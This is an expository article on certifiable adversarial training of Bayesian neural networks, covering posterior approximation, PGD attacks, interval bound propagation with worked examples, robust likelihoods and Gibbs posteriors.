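# Certifiable adversarial training of Bayesian neural networks

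## Bayesian neural networks, adversarial examples and certificates

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whereas an ordinary network has one value for each weight. A BNN predicts by averaging the outputs of many weight settings, and wide disagreement among those outputs suggests that the prediction is uncertain. Certifiable adversarial training shapes the distribution so that a later calculation can produce a certificate, a proof that no small change to a particular input alters the network's decision.

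Radford Neal and David MacKay did much of the founding work on Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) in the 1990s, when Bayesian methods were the state of the art for neural networks. Research on adversarial examples grew after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to tiny, deliberately chosen input changes that make an accurate classifier fail. Wicker, Chen and colleagues combined the two lines of research in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), and describe their method as the first to train certifiable BNNs directly. The combination is most appealing where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine or driving. A good uncertainty estimate lets a system pass a doubtful case to a doctor or another sensor, and a certificate rules out every failure of a stated kind around a given input.

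### From prior to prediction

Take a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. For an input x and weights w it computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. Before any data arrive, a prior p(w) states which weight settings are plausible; a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to all the correct labels in the training data D. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

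p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The posterior predictive is the prediction that results from averaging over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, one draws N weight settings from the posterior, runs the N networks and averages their probabilities. If three sampled networks give a class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the posterior predictive probability is estimated as 0.6. A single network could also output 0.6, but its output would not show that networks sampled from the posterior disagree strongly.

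Exact inference is infeasible for a network of useful size. The denominator p(D), or evidence, is an integral of likelihood times prior over all weight settings, a space that may have millions of dimensions. Neither this integral nor the predictive one has a closed form. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an introduction to the field, divides the usual methods for approximating the posterior into sampling, which replaces the integral with an average over draws, and variational inference, which replaces it with an optimisation problem.

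Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a sampling method. It simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density, and in the limit of a long run, the positions it visits are distributed according to the true posterior. Variational inference takes a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, which uses stochastic gradient descent. This standard training procedure repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss (a measure of how badly the network predicts the training labels). SWAG keeps the procedure running at a high, constant step size, records the weights along the way and fits a Gaussian to them. Sampling new networks from this Gaussian then takes little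 computation. Maddox and colleagues distinguish SWAG from ordinary regularised training, which may use a prior but ends with a single weight setting and so does no averaging.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern architectures with 512 TPU chips in parallel, and they note that a single HMC sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. They used HMC to study the posterior and do not recommend it for practical use. They found that approximations requiring less computation gave predictive distributions that differed from HMC's, and that standard variational inference was further from HMC than a plain ensemble of separately trained networks was. A guarantee proved for one approximate posterior therefore needs a further argument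 before it can be applied to another, or to the true posterior.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it is close to one the network classifies correctly. Close means within the ε-ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original in a stated norm. Most work on certified training uses the maximum norm, under which each coordinate can change by up to ε independently of the others. For an image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. For a BNN, Wicker and colleagues define the error in terms of the averaged prediction, so a perturbation that causes some of the sampled networks to misclassify the input counts only if it also changes the decision based on the average.

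The standard way to search an ε-ball for such an input is the PGD attack, short for projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (not the weights), takes a step of size α that raises the loss, and moves the result back into the ball if it has left it:

x ← project[ x + α · sign(∇ₓ L) ]

The search repeats this many times, usually from several random starting points. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

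Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around PGD. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average worst loss in the ε-ball around each training point:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in the ε-ball around x of L(w, x′, y) ]

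At each training step, PGD handles the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, by perturbing every image in the batch. The trainer then handles the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had an accuracy above 89% under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the corresponding accuracy was 46%.

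Robustness measured with PGD can be overstated, because the attack can miss adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that isolated, much worse points might exist where PGD does not reach. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts with ε = 0.1 on a seemingly robust digit classifier, and the worst image it found was still correctly classified as an eight. Exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classified as a two.

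### Why the truth lies between attacks and certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of test points that the network classifies correctly everywhere in their ε-balls. An attack that finds a misclassified input in a point's ε-ball proves that the point is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed such an input. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test points that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

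For each wrong class, a verifier computes a lower bound, over the whole ε-ball, on the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the logit of the wrong one. If all these bounds are positive, no input in the ball changes the decision. The survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) distinguishes complete verifiers, which fail to certify an input only when an adversarial example exists, from incomplete ones, which may also fail because their bounds are too loose. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test points that are both classified correctly and certified, is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

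Suppose a network classifies 92 of 100 test images correctly, PGD finds adversarial examples for 12 of those, and a verifier certifies 60. The network's robust accuracy on these 100 images is then between 60% and 80%, because the remaining 20 correctly classified images could be safe or unsafe. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter verifier could raise the lower bound.

A complete verifier would close the gap, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Approximation is also hard. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius a complete verifier could certify. This is why researchers are interested in fast verifiers that give looser bounds, and in networks trained to suit them.

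The same ordering holds for the loss during training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it as an inequality:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from certified bounds

Adversarial training reduces the left-hand term, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks often resist attacks well, but they are generally hard to verify, and a small lower bound does not show that the worst-case loss is small. Certified training reduces the right-hand term, which is an upper bound, so the worst-case loss can be no larger than that term.

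### Interval bound propagation, worked through

Training requires a bound on the right-hand term that is fast enough to recompute at every step. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method in use. It encloses the ε-ball in a box and passes the box through the network, computing at each layer a box that contains every value the layer can take. The derivation here follows Gowal and colleagues.

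Describe a box by its centre μ and its radius r, the half-width in each coordinate. A linear layer computes Wx + b. The centre simply passes through it. For the radius, consider one output of the layer, a weighted sum of the inputs. It is largest when every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the sum up: the upper end if the weight is positive, the lower end if the weight is negative. Each input thus contributes its radius times the absolute value of its weight. So

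μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. The activation function comes next. If it never decreases, as is the case for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one applies it to the two ends of each interval and has the new interval.

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two classes and no biases. The first-layer weights are [[1, −1], [2, 1]] and the output weights are [[−1, 1], [1, −0.5]]. The input is (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm.

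| Stage | Centre | Radius | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) | [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3] |
| Hidden layer, before ReLU | (0.3, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.3) | [0.1, 0.5] and [0.9, 1.5] |
| Hidden layer, after ReLU | (0.3, 1.2) | (0.2, 0.3) | unchanged, since all values are positive |
| Logits | (0.9, −0.3) | (0.5, 0.35) | [0.4, 1.4] and [−0.65, 0.05] |

The logit of class 1 is at least 0.4 everywhere in the ε-ball, and the logit of class 2 is at most 0.05. The network therefore predicts class 1 throughout the ball, and IBP certifies the decision.

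IBP bounds the worst-case probability by giving the true class its lowest logit and the other class its highest. The softmax of (0.4, 0.05) gives class 1 a probability of 0.587, compared with 0.769 on the unperturbed input, where the logits are 0.9 and −0.3. The network is small enough to find the true worst case by hand. Both hidden units stay positive over the whole box, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the margin between the logits is x₁ + 3.5x₂. The margin is smallest at the corner (0.4, 0.1), where it equals 0.75 and class 1 has probability 0.679. One step of the fast gradient sign method lands on that corner, so in this easy case an attack finds the exact worst case. IBP's bound of 0.587 is sound, because the probability never falls below it, but loose, because the true minimum is 0.679.

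The IBP bound is loose because its worst case combines a value of 0.5 for the first hidden unit with 0.9 for the second. The first value occurs only at the input (0.6, 0.1) and the second only at (0.4, 0.1), so no single input produces both. IBP bounds each hidden unit separately, ignoring that both depend on the same inputs. Gowal and colleagues remove some of the looseness by merging the last linear layer with the margin before taking bounds, a step they call elision. Elision doesn't help in this example because the looseness arises in the hidden layer, and the bound on the margin is 0.35 with or without it.

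If we widen the ball to ε = 0.15, the true margin is still at least 0.525, so the decision is safe. But the IBP bound is so loose that it falls to −0.075, and the certificate fails.

In deep networks the slack builds up from layer to layer, and IBP can be nearly useless on a network that has had no special training. Gowal and colleagues showed in 2018 that training can remove much of this slack. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at IBP's worst-case logits, raising ε slowly from zero, and this produced weights that kept the boxes tight. Computing a bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they reduced the verified error, the share of test images without a certified correct answer, from a previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%.

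Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best certified training methods still rely on IBP, most recently in combination with adversarial attacks. Melis and colleagues note that training with tighter bounds consistently produces worse networks, and they cite the explanation that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. Certified training in general reduces accuracy on clean, unperturbed inputs, which Kaulen and colleagues describe as far below that of conventional training. They argue for comparing methods along the whole trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, since a single reported setting can make a method look better than it is.

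### Calibration and out-of-distribution inputs

A certificate concerns a network's decision, not whether the probability attached to that decision is meaningful, and that probability is a large part of the reason for using a BNN. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is observed to be right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct if the network is calibrated.

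The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them are right, their accuracy is 0.85, which is 0.10 below their confidence. If the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 26 are right, their accuracy equals their confidence. The ECE weights each group's gap by its share of the predictions, so it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

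Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of their day were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much too confident. This is not true of every later design. *VOLTA* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which newer image architectures, including Vision Transformers, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. A low ECE also does not show that a network can tell the classes apart. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the most common class, with that class's overall frequency as its confidence, has an ECE close to zero. Other measures are therefore useful as well. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports two alongside ECE: the negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probabilities on correct labels, and the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. Both reward a network for telling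 the classes apart as well as for being well calibrated.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average over test data, whereas a certificate bounds the worst case over a ball of inputs, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

Out-of-distribution inputs break the usual assumption that test inputs are of the same sort as the training data. Wicker and colleagues showed pictures of clothing to BNNs trained on digits, and photographs of house numbers to BNNs trained on CIFAR-10. A digit classifier has no correct label for a picture of a shirt, so the best it can do is spread its probability over the ten digits. Researchers commonly measure this spread by entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Adversarial examples pose a different problem, since they sit within ε of an ordinary input and tend to look ordinary themselves.

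### What to ask of a guarantee

A statement such as "this BNN is robust on 70% of the test set" is ambiguous, partly because "this BNN" could mean the true posterior, an approximate posterior such as the Gaussian that SWAG fits, or a fixed set of sampled networks whose average the system uses. Theorems can describe the true posterior under idealised conditions, but nobody can compute it for a realistic network. Wicker and colleagues give certificates that hold exactly for a fixed set. If the system draws new weights for each prediction, they advise adding a statistical bound to cover the variation between draws.

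A certificate in the maximum norm covers only the ε-ball around one input. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the shifted picture may lie outside the ball even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Certified robust accuracy counts the test points that have such a certificate, and it gives little information about inputs that resemble none of them.

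Guarantees also differ in the confidence with which they hold. Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic verifiers, which never certify a point that has an adversarial example in its ball, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. For BNNs, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the probability of a violation by drawing networks from the posterior. Each draw is an ordinary network that existing tools can verify. They keep drawing until the estimate is within a chosen error of the true probability, except with a chosen small probability. This confidence accounts only for sampling error. If the draws come from an approximate posterior, taking more of them improves the estimate for that approximation but does not bring the approximation closer to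 the true posterior.

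## How adversarial training is written into Bayesian inference

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues defined it, replaces the loss at each training point with the highest loss in the ε-ball around it, then looks for one good setting of the weights. Bayesian inference instead keeps every setting and weights it by the product of a prior and a likelihood. Combining the two requires deciding where in that product to account for the attacker. Different choices lead to different posteriors, only some of which lend themselves to certificates.

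### The robust likelihood

Wicker and colleagues put the attacker in the likelihood. For one weight setting w, the standard likelihood of a training point (x, y) is the softmax probability σ_y(f(x, w)) that the network f gives to the label y. They replace it with the lowest value that this probability takes anywhere in the ε-ball:

worst_ε(y | x, w) = min over x′ in the ε-ball around x of σ_y(f(x′, w))

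They also let ε vary. The user picks a distribution over ε, and the robust likelihood is the average of the worst value under that distribution:

p_rob(y | x, w) = average over ε of worst_ε(y | x, w)

If ε is always 0, the ball contains only x and the formula gives the standard likelihood. Otherwise, posterior probability shifts from weight settings that classify x confidently but misclassify nearby points to those that classify correctly across the ball.

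Their main experiments use just two values, ε = 0 with probability λ and ε = η with probability 1 − λ. The robust likelihood is then a weighted sum:

p_rob(y | x, w) = λ · σ_y(f(x, w)) + (1 − λ) · worst_η(y | x, w)

They set λ to 0.25, so the worst case has three quarters of the weight. With η = 0.1, the small network from the background section gives class 1 a probability of 0.769 on the clean input and 0.679 at the worst point of the ball. The robust likelihood of class 1 is therefore 0.25 × 0.769 + 0.75 × 0.679 = 0.702.

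The robust likelihood takes the logarithm after computing the weighted sum. Gowal and colleagues, who trained ordinary networks, also weighted a clean term and a worst-case term, but they took the logarithm of each before adding them. Suppose a network gives the true label probability 0.99 on the clean input and 0.01 at the worst point. With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihood is 0.255 and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 1.37. Adding the two losses with the same weights gives 3.46. However bad the worst case becomes, the loss from the robust likelihood at this point cannot exceed 1.4, while the weighted sum of losses grows without limit. A setting of the network's weights can therefore fail badly on a few hard points and still keep appreciable posterior probability, and this effect grows with λ.

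Wicker and colleagues also tried two continuous distributions for ε, the Rayleigh and the exponential, and estimated the average from ten draws per batch. With IBP training, both gave worse overall robustness than the two-value choice. Both distributions allow arbitrarily large values of ε. A large enough ball around a picture of a three contains pictures of eights, so no classifier can be correct throughout every ball these distributions allow.

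For regression, the likelihood is a Gaussian centred on the network's output. The output ranges over an interval as the input moves through the ball, and the robust likelihood uses the error at the end of the interval further from the label. If the outputs run from 1.7 to 2.4 and the label is 2.1, the error is 0.4.

### A lower bound that inference can use

Finding the exact minimum is an NP-complete problem even for one fixed network, so Wicker and colleagues substitute a bound from IBP. A BNN causes no extra difficulty at this stage. The likelihood is a function of one weight setting at a time, so each evaluation concerns one ordinary network. IBP's worst-case logits give the true class a probability no higher than the true minimum. Averaging over ε preserves the inequality, and this is their Proposition 1:

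p_IBP(y | x, w) ≤ p_rob(y | x, w)

For the example network, IBP gives a worst-case likelihood of 0.587, compared with the exact value of 0.679. The bound on the robust likelihood is therefore 0.25 × 0.769 + 0.75 × 0.587 = 0.632. The corresponding losses are 0.26 for the standard likelihood, 0.35 for the exact robust likelihood and 0.46 for the IBP bound.

The bound consists of matrix products, absolute values, activation functions and a softmax, so backpropagation can differentiate it with respect to the weights. That is all most approximate inference methods need. The variational algorithm approximates the posterior by a Gaussian with a mean μ and a precision s (the inverse of the variance) for each weight, and runs as follows:

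1. Set μ and s to the values of the prior.
2. Draw a batch of training points.
3. Draw one weight setting, w = μ + z/√(ns), where z is standard Gaussian noise and n is the number of training points.
4. Pass the batch through the network with weights w to get the clean probabilities.
5. Pass the ε-ball around each point through the same network with IBP, which gives a lowest and a highest value for every logit.
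6. Build the worst-case logits from the lowest value for the true class and the highest value for each other class.
7. Apply the softmax to get the worst-case probabilities.
8. Compute the loss, −log(λ · clean + (1 − λ) · worst), and add the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prior and the current Gaussian, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are.
9. Update the precision with s ← (1 − α)s + α∇²(loss) and the mean with μ ← μ − α∇(loss)/s, where α is the learning rate. Return to step 2.

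Only steps 5 to 8 are new. Step 9 makes the Gaussian narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply, and because the loss now includes the worst case, the width of the posterior depends on the worst case too. Replacing step 9 with another update rule turns the procedure into Bayes by Backprop or one of several other variational methods. Wicker and colleagues print the prior as the first argument of the KL divergence, whereas standard variational inference puts the approximate posterior first. During training they gradually raise η to a final value 10% above the radius they hope to certify.

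HMC needs one change. The potential energy of its simulated particle at w is the negative logarithm of prior times likelihood, which now becomes

U(w) = −log p(w) − Σ log(λ · clean + (1 − λ) · worst)

with the sum running over the training points. The particle's kinetic energy has nothing to do with the likelihood and stays as it was. Wicker and colleagues start the robust chain from weights that stochastic gradient descent has already trained, because a random draw from the prior would begin too far from the region of interest.

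A long HMC run of this kind approaches the posterior for p_IBP, which differs from the posterior for p_rob. IBP is looser for some weight settings than for others, and the settings with tighter boxes gain posterior probability. At ε = 0.15, the example network is safe but IBP cannot certify it. Its exact worst-case probability is 0.628, while the IBP bound is only 0.481. Inference with IBP therefore favours networks that IBP can verify over robust networks that it can't.

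### What a good fit to the training data implies

Wicker and colleagues claim that a perfect fit excludes adversarial examples. The negative log-likelihood of the training set reaches its lowest possible value, zero, only if every training point has a robust likelihood of 1, which means the network gives the true label probability 1 throughout the ball around each point. The same holds for the IBP version, because if the lower bound is 1, the robust likelihood must also be 1.

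The claim is correct, but it assumes that some weight setting attains the minimum, and none does, because a softmax of finite logits is always less than 1. It also covers only the balls around training points, and a network can fit those perfectly and still fail near a test point.

A fit that is merely good has a more useful consequence. What follows is a fresh calculation, not a published result. The clean probability is at most 1, so the robust likelihood is at most λ + (1 − λ) · worst. Rearranging gives

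worst ≥ (p_rob − λ) / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.25, if the robust likelihood is above 0.625, the worst-case probability must be above one half. The correct class then has a higher probability than any other class throughout the ball, so the network with those weights has no adversarial example there. For general λ, the threshold is (1 + λ)/2. Training computes p_IBP, which is a lower bound on p_rob, so the same test works with p_IBP. The example network's value of 0.632 is just above the 0.625 threshold.

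The training loss also limits how many training points can lack a safety guarantee. A likelihood of 0.625 corresponds to a loss of 0.47. If the IBP loss of some weight setting, excluding the KL term, averages 0.1 over the training points, then at most 0.1/0.47, or about 21%, of the points can have a loss of 0.47 or more. The network is provably safe around all the others. If every network in a fixed set passes the test at a given point, the averaged probability of the true label also exceeds one half throughout the ball, so the set's decision is safe there too. These guarantees don't extend to test points, which need a separate calculation after training.

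### Training against an attack instead of a bound

Before the robust likelihood, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, had placed a PGD attack inside variational inference. Ordinary variational inference maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected log-likelihood under the approximate posterior q minus the KL divergence from q to the prior. They keep the second part and let an attacker choose the inputs in the first:

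maximise over q: Σ min over x′ in the ε-ball of E_q[log p(y | x′, w)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

Here q is a Gaussian with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight. For each batch, the algorithm runs several steps of PGD and draws new weights at every step, so that the perturbation is optimized against the distribution instead of one network. It then holds the perturbed images fixed, draws weights once more, computes the loss on those images and adjusts the means and standard deviations. The network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, but Liu and colleagues report that training takes only slightly longer than ordinary adversarial training.

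They found that the KL term could be too strong for a small dataset or a large network, so they multiplied it by a factor α between 0 and 1. Apart from an overall scale, this is the same as counting each training point 1/α times. With α = 0.1, each image counts ten times, and the resulting distribution over the weights is narrower than Bayes' theorem would make it. That may help accuracy, but it weakens the case for treating the spread of the weights as an accurate measure of uncertainty.

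The order of the minimum and the expectation also matters. In Adv-BNN, the attacker picks one perturbation for all the networks in q, whereas the robust likelihood uses the worst input for each network separately. For example, in a ball with only two inputs, one network might give the true label probability 0.9 at the first input and 0.3 at the second, while an equally probable network does the reverse. Adv-BNN's expected log-likelihood is −0.65 at either input, because one of the networks always gives the true label 0.9. The expected log of the robust likelihood is −1.20. The averaged prediction is 0.6 at both inputs, so neither input changes the decision, and Adv-BNN's objective is closer to the behaviour of the deployed average. The robust likelihood is stricter than it needs to be when networks have different worst inputs.

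Wicker and colleagues remark that Adv-BNN does not extend directly to other inference methods, whereas the robust likelihood does. This is because the minimum in Adv-BNN depends on the whole distribution q, so it does not define a likelihood for a single weight setting. HMC, for example, visits one setting at a time and has no q to average over.

The more serious weakness is the attack. At each step, the original attack computed its gradient from a single draw of the weights, which can point in an unrepresentative direction. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, reproduced the reported robustness on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and then averaged the gradient over several draws before each step.

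| Accuracy under attack on STL-10 | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, adversarially trained, PGD | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, gradient from one draw per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradient | 30.3% | 8.6% |

Against the attack with averaged gradients, the Bayesian network lost its advantage. Liu and colleagues had checked for a weak attack by running PGD for up to 1,000 steps, expecting the noise in the gradients to cancel, and accuracy had hardly changed. Zimmermann also found that more steps made no difference, so lengthening the attack could not have exposed the problem. When he retrained Adv-BNN with averaged gradients, its accuracy against the averaged attack was 31.2% and 13.4%. This was higher than the ordinary network's, but he thought the choice of settings might explain the gain. He tested only this dataset because the published code for the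 others had problems.

The episode illustrates a general point about training. If p_attack is the value that results when an attack supplies the worst case, the ordering of losses from the background section becomes, for likelihoods:

p_IBP ≤ p_rob ≤ p_attack

If training raises p_IBP at a point to 0.7, the robust likelihood there is at least 0.7, and at λ = 0.25 the decision is safe. Raising p_attack to 0.7 gives no such guarantee, because the network may have become harder to attack with that particular method without becoming safer. For example, suppose the true label's probability drops to 0.05 in a narrow region of the ball, but PGD misses that region and the lowest probability it finds is 0.90. Training against PGD favors this network over one whose probability never falls below 0.68. Training with IBP does not, because the IBP lower bound for the first network is at most 0.05.

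For comparison, Wicker and colleagues also trained with PGD's estimate in the robust likelihood instead of the IBP bound. The resulting posteriors resisted PGD but received almost no certificates from IBP. This does not prove them unsafe, since IBP can fail to certify safe networks, but it means that training produced almost no robustness that a verifier of that kind could confirm.

### Is the robust likelihood a probability?

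Wicker and colleagues call the robust likelihood "a well defined probability" because it results from averaging over ε. Its value always lies between 0 and 1. But for Bayes' theorem to have its usual meaning, the likelihood must also be a probability distribution over labels, so for given x and w, its values for all possible labels must sum to 1.

The worst-case probabilities of the labels don't generally sum to 1, because each label's probability is lowest at a different input. Another calculation on the example network, not taken from any of the papers, shows this. The probability of class 1 is lowest at the corner (0.4, 0.1), where it is 0.679. The probability of class 2 is lowest at the opposite corner (0.6, 0.3), where the margin is 1.65 and the probability is 0.161. These two exact worst cases sum to 0.84. Mixing in the clean probabilities with λ = 0.25 raises the sum to 0.88, while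 using IBP's bounds for the worst cases, without the clean term, lowers it to 0.70. The shortfall from 1 also varies with the weights. It is zero if the network's output is constant over the ball, and it grows with the network's sensitivity.

The obvious fix is to divide by the sum. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, mention the possibility of making a likelihood robust before normalising it, which would give a true likelihood. In the two-class example, however, dividing raises the worst-case probability of class 1 to 0.679/0.84 = 0.81, which is higher than the clean probability of 0.769. Normalising would thus give a correct network a higher likelihood for being more sensitive to its input. If the margin is m at the centre of the ball and varies by r in either direction, the normalised odds of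 class 1 rise from e^m when r is 0 towards e^(2m) as r increases.

Another repair is to add an outcome, "no label", and assign it the missing probability. This always works because the minima never sum to more than 1, and it leaves the posterior unchanged because no training point has that outcome. The repair is artificial, however, because the network that makes the predictions afterwards has no such outcome.

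The Gibbs posterior avoids the difficulty altogether. Sabanayagam and colleagues start from a known fact: among all distributions over the weights, the exact Bayesian posterior is the one that minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence to the prior. One can put any loss L(w) in place of the negative log-likelihood, and the minimiser is then

q(w) = exp(−L(w)) p(w) / ∫ exp(−L(v)) p(v) dv

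This is the Gibbs posterior. Its only normalising constant is an integral over weights, so exp(−L) need not sum to 1 over labels. For a classifier the loss is never negative, so exp(−L) is at most 1 and the integral is finite. Sabanayagam and colleagues take L to be the sum of the worst-case losses in the balls around the training points. This gives the product of the worst-case probabilities times the prior, as the robust likelihood does at λ = 0. Using −log p_rob as the loss gives the matching results for other values of λ.

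The robust posterior is therefore the same distribution under either description, and the certificates computed from it are unchanged. Only the interpretation differs, because a Gibbs posterior, unlike one derived from Bayes' theorem, is not meant to represent updated beliefs about the process that produced the labels. A loss also has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best weights unchanged, ignoring the prior, but narrows the posterior. The width of a robust posterior thus depends partly on the scale chosen for the loss, and only tests on data can show whether its uncertainty is calibrated.

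### A case with an exact worst case

In linear regression, Sabanayagam and colleagues can write the adversarial loss down exactly, with no need for IBP or an attack. The prediction is the inner product w·x, and the attacker may move x by a distance of at most ε in the Euclidean norm. The most effective move is straight along w or straight against it, which changes the prediction by ε‖w‖. The attacker picks the direction that takes the prediction further from y, so the worst squared error is

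(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²

With w = (3, 4) and x = (1, 1), the prediction is 7. If the label is 6.5, the error is 0.5. The length of w is 5, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker raises the prediction by 0.5, to 7.5, by moving x to (1.06, 1.08). This doubles the error to 1 and quadruples the squared error.

Expanding the square shows that the attacker adds two terms to the ordinary squared error. The first, 2ε‖w‖|y − w·x|, grows with both the weights and the error. The second, ε²‖w‖², has the same form as a Gaussian prior centred on zero and pulls the weights towards zero. Unlike a real prior's pull, this pull does not fade as data accumulate, because every training point adds another copy of the term. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, and Sabanayagam and colleagues sample from it with a version of HMC. They extend the closed form to logistic regression and related models, where only two candidate perturbations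 need comparing. They also use the robust posterior to derive bounds on the expected loss on new data.

The normalisation problem also affects the worst-case Gaussian, whose integral over y is 2(1 − Φ(ε‖w‖/σ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the label noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With the numbers above and σ = 1, the integral is 0.62 instead of 1, so the Gibbs reading is necessary even in the simplest model.

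### Distributions over attacks

One can model the attacker with a probability distribution instead of assuming the worst input. In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu (2018) set up a game in which a learner and an adversary take turns drawing random samples. The learner draws weights w given a perturbed dataset D′, with probability proportional to exp(−L(D′, w)) times the prior. The adversary draws a perturbed dataset given the weights, with probability proportional to exp(L(D′, w) − α · cost), where the cost grows with the size of the changes. This alternation is called Gibbs sampling, and it normally converges to a joint distribution with these two conditional distributions.

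Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, argue that no joint distribution agrees with both the learner's rule and the adversary's rule. To agree with the learner's rule, a joint distribution must have the form exp(−L(D′, w)) times the prior times a function g of the datasets alone. But to agree with the adversary's rule as well, g would have to be proportional to exp(2L(D′, w) − α · cost), which depends on the weights.

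A small example with two weight settings and two datasets shows the conflict. The loss is 0 if the weights and dataset match and 1 if they don't, and the prior probabilities are equal, as are the costs. Given a dataset, the learner's rule makes the matching weights e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the others. Given the weights, the adversary's rule makes the mismatched dataset 2.7 times as probable as the matching one. In a joint distribution, the learner's rule requires the product of the two matched probabilities to be e² ≈ 7.4 times the product of the two mismatched ones, and the adversary's rule requires the reverse, so no joint distribution satisfies both.

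The printed proof omits a step. The adversary's rule fixes probabilities only up to a factor that may depend on the weights, so the argument fails if the loss is the sum of one part that depends only on the data and another that depends only on the weights. In that case, a given perturbation would raise every network's loss by the same amount, so looking for robust weights would make no sense. The conclusion holds for any loss of practical interest. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the method, had already complained in 2018 that an analysis of the joint posterior was missing. Arce and colleagues object that the algorithm's output is not a posterior, but they leave open whether the algorithm is useful in practice.

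Their own proposal is a stochastic channel, a distribution p(x′ | x, w) over the corrupted inputs x′ that an attacker might produce from x. For training, they assume that each label arises from an unseen corrupted input instead of the recorded one, and they average over the possibilities:

p(y | x, w) = ∫ p(y | x′, w) p(x′ | x, w) dx′

The channel may be plain Gaussian noise, a standard attack with noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a separate neural network that learns to produce attacks. Prediction then takes no more computation than with an ordinary BNN, because the defence is contained in the posterior. Arce and colleagues also describe a defence that trains on clean data and tries to infer the original input when a suspicious one arrives. In its simplest form, this requires access to the whole training set for every prediction.

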